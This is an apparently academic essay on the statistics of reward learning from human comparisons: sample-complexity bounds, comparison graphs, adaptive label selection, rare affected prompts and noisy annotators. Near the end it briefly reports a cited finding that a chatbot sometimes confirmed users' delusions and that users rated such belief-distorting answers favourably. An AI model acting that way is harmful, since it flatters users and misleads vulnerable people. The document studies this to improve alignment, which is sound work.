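Risky choices also depend on the size of the gap between rewards. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a safe action has a reward of 0, and a gamble gives an unknown reward with probability 40% and a loss of 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth -0.2 on average if the unknown reward is 1, so the safe action is better, but it is worth 0.2 if the unknown reward is 2, so the gamble is better. If a person always picks the unknown reward over zero when both are certain, we can't tell from those choices whether it is 1 or 2.

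Strength also determines how far training moves a language model from its starting point. Developers usually add a penalty on this movement, and Li and Yan give the formula for the best policy under this penalty. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(g/c), where g is their reward gap and c is the weight of the penalty. With c = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 2 by 7.4. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving c, so a developer who tunes c by trial and error can compensate for a common factor in the rewards without knowing it. Li and Yan report penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. With weights that small, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by at least exp(50), so the difference between a gap of 1 and a gap of 2 matters only for answers that the starting model would almost never have given.

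## Models with many features, and which comparisons are asked

Reward models usually weigh many features of an answer, so two of them can agree on most pairs of answers and disagree on a few. Researchers often study linear reward models, in which an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its d numerical features. Zhu and colleagues note that for language models, the features usually come from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Let θ1 and θ2 be the weights of reward models A and B. Each model's reward gap for a pair of answers is then the weighted sum of the differences between the answers' features.

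### How much n comparisons can reveal

Consider one comparison by an annotator of precision 1, and let s and t be the gaps that A and B give to the pair. Suppose A is true, hold s fixed and let t vary. D is zero when t = s, and its slope at any t is the difference between the two models' win probabilities. The Bradley–Terry curve never climbs by more than 1/4 per unit of gap, so the slope is at most |t-s|/4 in size. Adding up the slope from s to t gives

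D ≤ (s-t)²/8.

Over n comparisons, the total is at most

(n/8) × V

nats, where V is the average of (s-t)² over the compared pairs. Pinsker's bound becomes n ≥ 16(1-2e)²/V, or about 13/V for an error of 5%.

This limit is nearly exact for small gaps. For the opposite-verdict pair with a gap of 0.2, V is 0.16 and the limit is 0.0200 nats per label, while the true D is 0.0199. For gaps of 10 and 11, the limit is about 7,500 times the true D.

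V counts only the differences that appear in the compared pairs. Suppose θ1 rewards formal language and θ2 doesn't. If annotators compare only two formal replies or two casual ones, formality cancels out of every gap, and the labels provide no evidence about this disagreement.

The same thing can happen with ten answers to a single prompt, split into two groups of five. A scores each answer in the first group 0.2 and each answer in the second group 0. B also scores the first group 0.2, but it scores the second group 0.4. Two answers from the same group have a gap of 0 under both models. Two answers from different groups have a gap of 0.2 under both models, but in opposite directions, so the tester needs 271 labels on such pairs for an error of 5%.

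Suppose annotators line up the answers, one group after the other, and compare each answer with the next. Only one of the nine pairs has an answer from each group, so the tester needs 2,439 labels. If annotators instead compare all 45 possible pairs equally often, 25 pairs have an answer from each group and 488 labels are enough. If no pair does, V is zero and no number of labels is enough.

### The comparison graph

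*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes such data by a comparison graph. Each answer is a point, a line joins each compared pair, and the line's weight is the pair's share of the comparisons. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path of lines links any two answers. Otherwise one could add the same amount to every score in one separate piece of the graph without changing any label probability.

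A connected set of comparisons can still be inefficient. Suppose the scores of A and B have the same average and a fixed sum of squared differences. Some patterns of difference are easier to detect than others, and the hardest one to detect determines how many comparisons it takes to learn all the scores. The following numbers are for the ten answers when the gaps are small.

| Comparisons asked | Share crossing the groups | Labels to detect the lifted group | Cost of the least visible difference, relative to all pairs |
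|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 25 in 45 | 488 | 1 |
| One answer against each of the other nine | 5 in 9 | 488 | 2 |
| A chain of nine pairs | 1 in 9 | 2,439 | about 20 |
| One crossing pair, repeated | all | 271 | unlimited |

The second and third rows both use nine pairs, but the chain does much worse. The difference between reward models that it has most trouble detecting is a slow drift in scores from one end of the chain to the other, which changes each gap between neighbours only slightly. With 100 answers, the chain's disadvantage grows from a factor of 20 to about 2,000.

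The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ, of the graph's Laplacian determines this. The Laplacian is the matrix that turns a list of score differences into V. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to all scores changes nothing. λ is the value of V for the least visible list of differences whose squares add up to 1.

Shah and colleagues give each of d answers its own free score and prove two pairs of bounds. Measured by V, the best achievable expected error in the estimated scores is of order d/n, and maximum likelihood achieves it. This rate doesn't depend on the graph, because V ignores any error the comparisons can't detect. The sum of squared errors in the scores does depend on the graph. Its expected value under maximum likelihood is at most of order d/(λn), and no choice of pairs can bring the worst case below order d²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often reaches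 this limit, since λ is then 2/(d-1). On a chain, λ is close to π²/d³, and the upper bound grows to order d⁴/n.

These results assume that the scores lie within a known range and that the experimenter chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels. Without a known range, the worst-case error is infinite, for the same reason that large gaps take many comparisons to measure.

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so across many prompts the comparison graph has at least one separate piece per prompt. If every answer had its own free score, labels on one prompt would carry no information about another. Shared features let a reward model generalise across prompts and reduce the number of unknowns from one per answer to d, the number of features.

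### From two candidates to many

The bound of 13/V does not depend on d, the number of features. Two candidates differ in one direction, however many features they have, so the tester only has to decide between them, whereas a learner that estimates all the weights has to determine many quantities at once.

Suppose there are 100 features, and each has its own pair of answers that differ only in that feature. Each pair has a gap of 0.2, but the learner doesn't know in which direction. Finding one direction with a 5% chance of error takes 271 labels, which give no information about the other 99. Finding all 100 this way takes 27,100 labels, and an average of five directions will be wrong. To have a 95% chance of getting all 100 right, the learner needs a chance of error of about 0.05% on each, which takes roughly 1,075 labels per feature.

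Assouad's method turns this into a general lower bound that also covers pairs differing in many features at once. It uses 2^d candidates, one for each way of setting the d weights to +s or -s, and applies the two-point argument to each sign separately. Reversing one sign changes a pair's gap by 2s times the difference in that feature. If the squared feature differences of any pair add up to at most 1, the inequality above implies that one label carries at most s²/2 nats about all d signs combined. Since determining each sign takes a fixed amount of information, the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to d/s².

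The result depends on how one measures the error. If the squared errors of the weights must sum to less than ε², the relevant s² is about ε²/d, and the number of labels grows as d²/ε². This agrees with the d²/n limit of Shah and colleagues.

Fano's method asks a learner to pick the right model from a large set of M candidates. If n labels give at most K nats between any two of them, Fano's inequality puts the error at no less than

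1 - (K + ln 2)/ln M.

With d features, one can choose at least 2^(d/8) sign combinations so that any two differ in at least an eighth of their signs. The logarithm of M is then proportional to d, so K and n must be too. For the 100 features with gaps of 0.2, this method gives a minimum of about 380 labels, while Assouad's method with Pinsker's inequality gives about 8,100. Both methods show that the number of labels needed is proportional to d, but neither gives a practical estimate of how many to collect.

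### Covering the answers that matter

Zhu and colleagues extend the upper bound of Shah and colleagues from free scores to arbitrary known features. The error of the maximum-likelihood weights, measured by V, is of order d/n with high probability. A small error by this measure doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a language model trained on the rewards may favour answers that the data hardly cover.

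Suppose annotators have compared the good answers to a prompt thousands of times, but a poor answer only once, with the best one. The true reward gap between the two is 1, so the poor answer had a 27% chance of winning. If it did, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the model allows, because it has no other labels. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then picks the poor one and loses 1. Its expected loss is at least 0.27, however many labels annotators add for the other answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with only four answers in which the loss persists at every sample size.

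Their more cautious method considers all weights that fit the labels reasonably well and judges each policy by the least favourable of them. An answer with a single comparison could still be very bad, so the method avoids it. Its loss is at most of order

Λ√(d/n),

where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best answers. For more than six features, and enough data, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order for every problem with the same Λ. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. The data don't have to cover bad answers, because the method can avoid those without knowing how bad they are.

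Algorithms of this kind are hard to run on neural networks. Zhu and colleagues point out that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model has a similar effect, since it keeps the model's answers close to those the data cover.

### Pairs that never appear within a prompt

Shah and colleagues also analyse numerical ratings and find that the error depends on the number of answers and measurements in the same way as with comparisons, up to constant factors. The choice between ratings and comparisons then depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is.

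Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study whether a developer who already has numerical ratings should fit the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings on the same prompt. Fitting differences removes anything that shifts all ratings on a prompt by the same amount. In the linear case, the main term of the error bound for fitting differences is proportional to the number of independent feature directions that vary between answers to the same prompt, divided by the number of ratings. A feature that all answers to a prompt share, such as the prompt's topic, doesn't add to the number of directions. The bound for fitting the ratings directly has extra terms for prompt-level shifts that the features can't represent.

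Fitting differences has a disadvantage when answers to the same prompt rarely differ in an important way. Lee and colleagues simulated this by making nearly all answers to each prompt fall on one side of the feature that determined the reward. With no prompt-level shift, fitting the ratings directly gave better policies in every simulated problem that included some answers from the other side. As the shift grew, fitting differences became better.

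Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on answers from a small Llama model to 800 training prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, fitting differences led to better choices of answer for all three. At 512 answers, it reduced the average shortfall from the best answer by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Their theory covers numerical differences and squared errors, and they leave extending it to Bradley–Terry labels for future work.

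### How developers generate the pairs

Developers often build comparisons by best-of-N sampling. They generate N answers to a prompt, pick the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N has two opposing effects on how well a learner can rank answers. It widens the target reward gaps roughly in proportion to N, so the learner can make larger errors before it misorders two answers. But it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs.

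Pukdee and colleagues measure this concentration by connectivity. For any two reward functions, they divide V over the training comparisons by V over the test comparisons, and connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. If the test uses all pairs of the ten answers equally, connectivity is about 0.05 for the chain, 0.5 for comparing one answer with each of the others, and zero for a single repeated pair. When developers pair the best of N answers with the worst, the comparisons get closer to a single repeated pair as N grows, because the same two answers keep coming up.

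In tests on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, 2,048 labels that each picked the best of 16 answers gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels that each picked the better of two. The smaller set needed twice as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues say that a knockout tournament takes at most log2(N) comparisons to find the best of N answers, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 answers has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so building the smaller set this way would take 30,720 human judgments. The smaller set saves annotators' time only if they can spot the best answer at a glance, as may be possible with images, or if a program chooses it, as a reward model did in this experiment.

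### Choosing comparisons as the labels come in

So far the pairs have been fixed in advance, but a learner can also use the labels it already has to choose the next pair. Gaikwad showed that the divergences still add up label by label, and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses this chain rule for linear reward models. With two known candidates, the best plan is therefore to keep asking about the pair with the largest D. In the example with ten answers, asking only about crossing pairs reduces the number of labels needed from 2,439 on the chain to 271.

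The tester can reduce the number further by stopping as soon as one candidate has 15 more labels in its favour than the other. At a gap of 0.2, the probability of choosing the wrong candidate is 1/(1 + exp(3)), or 4.7%, and the test takes 136 labels on average. About one run in eleven takes more than the 271 labels of the fixed test, so a developer who pays for labels in advance can't budget for only the average.

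Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, prove a lower bound that allows for both adaptive choice and early stopping. Their learner has to find the better answer in every pair on a list, with a probability of at most e of making any mistake. The average number of labels is at least

ln(1/(2.4e))/D*.

The learner chooses what share of the labels each pair receives. These shares determine the average D per label against each alternative model that orders some pair differently. The alternative with the lowest average is the hardest to rule out. D* is the highest this lowest average can be across all choices of shares.

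With only one possible alternative, D* is the D of the most divergent pair. For a gap of 0.2 in opposite directions and an error of 5%, the bound is 107 labels, not far below the 136 that the stopping rule needs. If the learner doesn't know the size of the gap, it also has to rule out models in which the other answer is better by a tiny amount. This reduces D* to a quarter of its earlier value and raises the bound to about 426 labels.

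To order every pair correctly, a learner should use most of its labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps. Zhao and Jun illustrate this with d separate pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Always choosing the pair with the most uncertain gap spreads the labels evenly and requires on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule requires only on the order of d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. It keeps a range of plausible values for each gap and chooses the pair whose range extends furthest past zero on both sides.

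Suppose there are 100 pairs, one of which has the small gap of 0.1, and the learner is allowed a 5% chance of error on each pair. The close pair needs about 1,080 labels and each of the others needs 11. Collecting 1,080 labels for every pair takes 108,000 labels, while collecting only as many as each pair needs takes about 2,200. A real learner needs somewhat more than 2,200 because it first has to find out which pair is close.

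In experiments on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, Zhao and Jun's rule gave higher test accuracy than random choice and four other selection rules. A rule designed to reduce overall uncertainty did well early but then stopped improving. Another, which always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap, started slowly and caught up later. Zhao and Jun prove an upper bound for a different, more complicated algorithm. It collects new labels for all its selected pairs at the end, because the statistical guarantee for its final estimate requires pairs that don't depend on earlier labels.

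### Choosing all pairs in advance

Annotation companies usually work in batches, so asking one question at a time is often impractical. Scheid and colleagues choose the whole set of pairs before collecting any labels. Their method selects pairs so that the least well-covered feature difference in the pool is covered as well as possible. They measure the largest shortfall from the best answer on any prompt. With d features and n labels, the expected shortfall is at most about 30d/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, when d is at least 16 and n is at least d², every method has a shortfall of at least d·exp(-5)/(4√n) on some problem.

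In both bounds, the number of labels grows as d² divided by the square of the allowed shortfall. Zhu and colleagues' bound has d in place of d², but the coverage factor Λ² can itself be of order d with the worst possible prompts. For the same shortfall, the upper bound is about 300 million times the lower bound, even without the logarithmic factor. A developer can therefore use the theory to predict how the number of labels needed changes when the number of features doubles, but not to decide how many labels to buy.

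Planning also requires access to the full pool of answers. Scheid and colleagues show that the shortfall can stay above a fixed constant, however many labels the method collects, if an adversary reveals the answers to one prompt at a time and the method must choose a pair of them before seeing the next prompt's answers.

### When adaptive choice goes wrong

A learner can also pick its comparisons badly because of the labels it has seen. Li and Yan give an example with one good answer, with a reward of 1, and two poor ones, each with a reward of 0. An existing method, VPO, favours answers whose advantage over a reference is uncertain, so when the good answer is the reference, it favours the two poor ones. Because VPO draws both sides of each comparison from the same language model, it keeps comparing the poor answers with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the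 good one.

Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the method remains at least 0.5 short of the best policy until round exp(R/c)/2. With a reward range R of 1 and a penalty weight c of 0.1, that is about round 11,000. To remedy this, they draw one answer from the current language model and the other from the previous one.

With neural networks, the set of plausible reward models is too large to search for the two that differ most. A common substitute is to train several models and ask people about the comparisons on which they disagree. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested how well disagreement among five models predicts errors. The models' average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of all test comparisons, and on 40.6% of the tenth on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps find errors, but it misses those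 that all five models share. Another AI system supplied the correct labels, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds comparisons where the models disagree with people.

### Does every algorithm need d/ε² comparisons?

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) study rewards that combine d objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with unknown weights. They state that any algorithm needs at least order d/ε² comparisons to find the best trade-offs between the objectives to within ε. Their proof uses only two candidates, so it is unclear where the factor of d comes from.

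The first candidate puts all its weight on the first objective. The second rotates the weights by an angle ε towards the second objective, giving weights of cos ε on the first and sin ε on the second. Each of the d options scores 1 on a single objective and 0 on the rest. The learner receives comparisons drawn uniformly from the d-1 pairs that include the first option. The two candidates' reward gaps differ by about ε on the pair of the first and second options, but only by about ε²/2 on every other pair. The factor d arises because the uniform draw picks the informative pair only once in every d-1 comparisons on average.

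A learner that chooses its own comparisons can ask about the informative pair every time, and the number of labels it needs then doesn't depend on d. With eleven objectives, ε = 0.1 and annotators of precision 1, the best test needs about 48,000 uniformly drawn labels for an error of 5%, but only about 4,900 labels on the informative pair. The proof therefore shows that poor coverage increases the number of labels needed, but it doesn't support the claim about "any algorithm".

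The written proof also sets the weight of every objective after the first to zero under both candidates, which contradicts the second candidate's weight of sin ε on the second objective. With those zeros, all pairs would be equally informative and there would be no reason to divide by d-1. Even with the correct weights and uniform sampling, the d/ε² rate holds only up to about 4/ε² objectives, or 400 in this example. Beyond that, the small differences on all the other pairs together provide more information than the one large difference.

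A learner that has to recover the direction of all the weights needs a number of comparisons that grows with d, even if it chooses every comparison itself. Assouad's method proves this by using 2^d candidates instead of two. If the feature differences have bounded length, as Cherukuri and Lala assume, the minimum is of order d²/ε², which is higher than the minimum they state. Their upper bound of order d/ε² appears to contradict this because it treats the curvature of the function that the learner minimises as constant, when that curvature has to shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

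## Models that differ only on rare prompts

A tester who chooses the comparisons can limit them to pairs on which the two reward models differ. But developers often have annotators label responses to whatever prompts users send. If A and B disagree on one prompt in a hundred, 99% of those labels carry no information about which model is true. Gaikwad used a two-point argument based on this situation to show that rare prompts with unreliable labels set a lower bound on the losses of RLHF.

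### Gaikwad's construction

In each of two possible worlds, a share α of all prompts is affected. On affected prompts, the first of two answers is better in one world and the second is better in the other. The better answer wins a comparison with probability 1/2 + m, where m is the margin. On all other prompts, the answers are equally good and the label is a fair coin flip.

If the lean points to different answers in the two worlds, the KL divergence of one label on an affected prompt is

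D = 2m ln((1/2 + m)/(1/2 - m)) = 4m·atanh(2m),

where atanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. This is the pair of models with opposite verdicts again, with a reward gap of 2·atanh(2m). A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 0.405 and gives D = 0.0811 nats.

Only labels on affected prompts add to the total divergence. A randomly drawn prompt is affected with probability α, so by the chain rule the total for n prompts with one label each is nαD. The tester's error is then at least ¼exp(-nαD), by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

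To turn this error into lost value, let γ be the average reward, over all prompts, that a policy loses by giving the worse answer on every affected prompt. A policy that gives the first answer on 70% of affected prompts loses 0.3γ in one world and 0.7γ in the other. A tester who names the first world with probability 70% has the same error probabilities, so every learning method corresponds to a test. In at least one of the worlds, its expected loss is therefore at least

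(γ/4)·exp(-nαD).

With α = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, that is 11% of γ.

Rarity also reduces γ, because a policy can lose value only on affected prompts. An earlier version of the paper did not account for this. It gave the average loss of a learner with too few labels as at least a tenth of the reward gap on an affected prompt, whatever the value of α. But at α = 0.01, a policy that is wrong on every affected prompt loses only a hundredth of that gap on average. The proof supports the stated loss only if at least a fifth of all prompts are affected.

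### Exponentially small error, not exponentially many labels

The original abstract said that any algorithm needs "exponentially many samples", exp(nαm²), to tell the two worlds apart. In the theorem, n is the number of samples, so this expression cannot be a sample size. What changes exponentially is the lower bound on the error, which falls as labels accumulate. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/(4e))/(αD),

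which is close to ln(1/(4e))/(8αm²) for small margins. Halving α doubles this minimum.

According to the abstract, a learner who can identify the affected prompts overcomes the exponential barrier with on the order of 1/(αm²) labels. The lower bound for a learner without this information has the same order, so the two results don't show that the information helps, although in some cases it helps a great deal.

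Gaikwad revised the paper twice in eleven days. The third version, from 15 September 2025, drops the exponential claim from the abstract, but the claim remains in the abstract on the paper's public listing page. The revised bound also has a factor of ¼ instead of ½. The earlier bound was too strong because its proof treated 8m² as an upper limit on D, when Pinsker's inequality makes it a lower limit. The error matters little, since 8m² and D differ by 1.4% at a margin of 0.1.

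### Which way the labels lean

The revised construction has a more serious problem. It defines the lean relative to the better answer and reverses it between the worlds, so if labels favour the better answer in the first world, they favour the worse answer in the second. But the better answer also changes between the worlds, so the two reversals cancel and labels favour the same answer in both.

| How labels lean on affected prompts | First answer wins, if it is better | First answer wins, if it is worse | Divergence |
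|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the better answer in one world, away from it in the other | 1/2 + m | 1/2 + m | 0 |
| Towards the better answer in both | 1/2 + m | 1/2 - m | 4m·atanh(2m) |
| Away from the better answer in both | 1/2 - m | 1/2 + m | 4m·atanh(2m) |

The first row is the construction as defined. With two answers, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the worlds are not identifiable and the tester's error stays at one half no matter how many comparisons are collected. Knowing which prompts are affected doesn't help, because the labels on those prompts also have the same distribution in both worlds.

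The stated rates hold in the second row. They also hold in the third row, the construction from the earlier version, if the tester knows that the labels are misleading and reverses them. A tester who doesn't know this can't tell whether a 60% win rate for the first answer means that it is better and the labels are sound, or that it is worse and the labels are misleading. The numbers below assume that the labels favor the better answer more often than not in both worlds.

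### Prompts drawn and labels bought

For α = 0.01, m = 0.1 and an allowed error of 5%, Pinsker's bound is 2 × 0.9²/(0.01 × 0.0811), or about 2,000 prompts, of which about 20 are affected. The formula for a majority vote gives about 65 labels on affected prompts, which requires drawing about 6,500 prompts. The exact binomial calculation gives 67 labels and about 6,700 prompts.

A tester who has both reward models can avoid buying 6,700 labels by computing each model's reward gap on every prompt first, then asking annotators to label only the prompts where the gaps differ. The tester doesn't need a separate detector to find those prompts.

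*Activized Learning* (2011) describes the same idea for noise-free classifiers. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs to which the remaining candidate classifiers give different labels. The learner can infer labels outside this region without asking for them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. Its method compares two models by searching a large pool of prompts and answers for the pairs on which the models' scores differ most, then collecting judgments only for those pairs.

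A developer who has only one reward model, and suspects it is wrong somewhere, can't search for prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose that every prompt has a cautious answer and a compliant one, and that annotators choose the cautious one half the time on unaffected prompts. On the 1% of prompts that are affected, they choose it 60% of the time in one case and 40% in the other. If the developer can't tell which prompts are affected, they can only count how often the cautious answer wins overall. It wins 50.1% of the time in the first case and 49.9% in the second, and telling the two cases apart takes about 680,000 labels.

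| Method | Prompts drawn | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker's lower bound | about 2,000 | about 20 |
| Majority vote on affected prompts | about 6,700 | 67 |
| Many labels on one affected prompt | about 300 | about 90 |
| Majority vote on all labels pooled | about 680,000 | about 680,000 |

Pooling reduces the margin from m to αm, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(αm)². Knowing which prompts are affected reduces the number of prompts drawn by a factor of about 1/α and the number of labels by about 1/α². Gaikwad's two theorems leave out this advantage because the lower bound already applies to testers who know everything except which world they are in.

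Pooling works only if the affected labels all lean the same way on something the developer can see, such as caution. If half of them lean towards caution and half away from it, the total stays at 50% in both worlds. The developer also has to know very accurately how often cautious answers win on unaffected prompts, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point is as large as the signal.

### Asking repeatedly about one prompt

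The method in the third row of the table works because, in the construction, the same answer is better on every affected prompt, so testing one is enough. The tester draws 300 prompts, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one affected prompt, and asks about 90 people to compare the two answers to that prompt. If none of the 300 is affected, the tester guesses. The total error is about 5%.

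The earlier version of Gaikwad's paper proposes a test of this kind for a learner who is told which prompts are affected. The learner draws prompts until an affected one appears, collects repeated labels on it and picks the majority answer. This takes on the order of 1/α draws to find the prompt, plus a number of labels that depends only on the margin. The paper gives the product of these two numbers instead of their sum, which is a valid upper limit but very loose when affected prompts are rare.

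Gaikwad also considers a sequential test on fresh prompts, which saves labels too. At a margin of 0.1, the learner can stop once one answer leads by eight labels. This takes 37 labels on average, and so about 3,700 prompts, with an error of 3.8%.

The proof of the earlier lower bound assumes that a learner without a detector cannot raise the share of its labels that fall on affected prompts above α. This is true if each label comes from a freshly drawn prompt, but not if the learner can ask many people about the same one. Labels on unaffected prompts are coin flips, so a prompt with a lasting 60–40 split is almost certainly affected. Once the learner finds such a prompt, it can use all its remaining labels there. Finding one still takes on the order of 1/(αm²) labels. After that, each tenfold cut in the error takes roughly a hundred more labels, whereas the bound for fresh prompts rises by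 about 2,800.

Real disagreements between reward models seldom have this structure. A might be right about medical prompts and B about legal ones, and then a thousand labels on one medical prompt would not show which model is better on legal prompts.

### When rare prompts cost labels as well

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, also counts labels and unlabelled examples separately. The learner must use noise-free labels to find a plane through the origin that separates two classes of points. Learning from a noise-free annotator who follows a linear reward model is the same problem, because each label depends only on which side of such a plane the difference between the two answers' features lies.

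A learner that can make up its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels to label all but a fraction ε of examples correctly. A learner that can only choose examples from a pool sometimes needs on the order of 1/ε labels, even if the pool is unlimited. Sharma proves that a pool-based learner comes close to the logarithmic rate if the pool eventually contains examples in or opposite to every direction and no plane through the origin has positive probability. The number of labels then doesn't depend on how rare the informative examples are.

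The number of examples the learner has to inspect does depend on how rare the informative ones are. With three or more features, for any limit on inspected examples set in advance, there is a distribution that satisfies both conditions but still requires the learner to request on the order of 1/ε labels. The proof places the informative examples in a region of vanishing probability. A developer who stops drawing prompts too early may therefore be unable to compensate with a few more labels.

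### Rare prompts with serious consequences

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose two reward models differ only on one of these groups, and annotators' labels there have a margin of 0.1. A tester still needs only 67 labels from that group for an error of 5%, but has to draw about 134,000 messages to find them in the first group and 670,000 in the second. If the tester instead labeled every message and pooled the results, the test would take about 270 million labels for the first group and 6.8 billion for the second.

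A random sample of 10,000 messages contains one message of the second kind on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* argues more generally that when there are many possible tasks, a finite sample systematically under-covers rare states with high losses.

Average reward also gives these messages little weight. If a bad answer to one message in 10,000 lowers the reward for that message by 9 units, the average falls by only 0.0009. A reward model that improves every ordinary answer by 0.001 would more than offset this. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the reward scale reflects the seriousness of the harm, and comparisons within a prompt don't measure that.

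OpenAI measures its models' behaviour in such conversations using ordinary traffic, and also tests them on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area of concern, selected because they are likely to produce bad answers. A random sample would need about two million messages to include 1,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts.

Failures can also be rare because the language model seldom gives a bad answer, even to a prompt that invites one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some queries, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Two reward models that differ only in how they score such an output agree on almost every pair of the language model's answers. At one harmful output per 10,000 answers, annotators would need about 670,000 plainly sampled answers to see 67 of them. The paper instead steers the model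 towards harmful outputs and uses statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often they would occur without steering.

Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model fail, is another way to find affected prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it finds failures without measuring how likely they are under ordinary use. This doesn't matter for telling A from B, because the likelihood ratio of a label depends on the pair of answers shown to the annotator, not on whether the prompt came from a user or a search. But the search doesn't measure α, which the developer needs to calculate γ and to decide how much a wrong choice between A and B would matter.

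### What a detector can and cannot supply

When affected prompts are rare, most of the prompts a detector flags can be false positives. Suppose a detector catches 90% of affected prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1% of all prompts are affected, 48% of the flagged prompts are actually affected. If 0.01% are affected, that share falls below 1%. OpenAI compares this to medical tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are highly accurate.

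Gaikwad allows for missed prompts by dividing by the share that the detector catches, so 90% detection raises the number of prompts to draw by a ninth. False alarms can cost far more. If they produce coin flips and the developer can't remove them, they dilute the labels again:

| Share affected | Flagged prompts truly affected | Labels bought | Prompts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | about 300 | about 16,000 |
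| 0.01% | 0.9% | about 850,000 | about 84 million |

If someone reads the flagged prompts and discards the false alarms, the number of labels needed falls back to 67. In the second row, that means reading about 7,500 flagged prompts from a pool of about 740,000. This doesn't recover the affected prompts that the detector misses. If those differ from the ones it catches, for instance because users hint at a crisis without naming it, the labels may not show which reward model is right about them.

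No detector of this kind shows whether the labels favour the better or the worse answer. The test in the earlier version of Gaikwad's paper assumes that the bias in the feedback is smaller than the true difference between the answers, so the labels still favour the better one. The impossibility proof in the same version assumes that the labels favour the worse one. If the proof's assumption holds, a learner who uses the test picks the worse answer and becomes more certain of it with every label.

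There is some evidence that user feedback on rare conversations can favor potentially harmful answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In 0.076% of them, the chatbot had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. These are ratings of single conversations, so they don't show which of two answers the users would have chosen. But the classifier could find these conversations, and the users' approval didn't indicate whether the answers were good for them.

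The direction has to come from judgments the developer has reason to trust. Because few labels are needed once the affected prompts are known, the developer may be able to afford experts. Clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If all the clinicians are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is right 82–87% of the time. In that case, the majority verdict of three to five clinicians would replace the 67 ordinary labels. But if they share a mistaken view of what helps a person in crisis, they will still agree with one another, and adding more clinicians won't correct the mistake.

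## Annotators who answer carelessly or inconsistently

The counts so far assume that every label records a choice the annotator really made. But annotators misread answers, click the wrong button, or stop reading and guess. If these mistakes are random, a tester can make up for them by collecting more labels. If they all push the labels in one direction, more labels can make the tester more certain of the wrong verdict.

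### What flipped labels cost

Let the flip rate, q, be the probability that a label shows the opposite of the annotator's choice. The first answer wins if the annotator chose it and the label is intact, or if the annotator rejected it and the label is flipped. Its recorded win rate is therefore

p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 1/2 + (1-2q)(p - 1/2).

If annotators randomly flip a fraction q of their labels, the margin shrinks by a factor of 1-2q. A flip rate of 25% halves the margin, and a flip rate of 50% reduces it to zero because the labels are then random.

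The KL divergence shrinks by at least the square of this factor. Written as an integral, the divergence between win rates p and r is

D = ∫ (p-x)/(x(1-x)) dx, from x = r to x = p.

Flipping each answer with probability q multiplies both p-x and dx by 1-2q. It also moves x towards one half, which increases the denominator x(1-x) and makes the integrand smaller. So the divergence after flipping is at most (1-2q)² times the original divergence D.

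This is a strong data-processing inequality. The ordinary inequality states that processing data cannot increase KL divergence. The strong version adds a constant that measures how much the processing must reduce it, which *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) calls a contraction coefficient. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) gives a formula for the coefficient under any noise applied to a binary label. If the noise flips labels at random with probability q, the formula reduces to (1-2q)².

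Both lower bounds on n are inversely proportional to D, so a flip rate of 25% at least quadruples them. At that rate, the majority vote needs about 1,090 labels instead of 271 for two models with opposite verdicts and a gap of 0.2.

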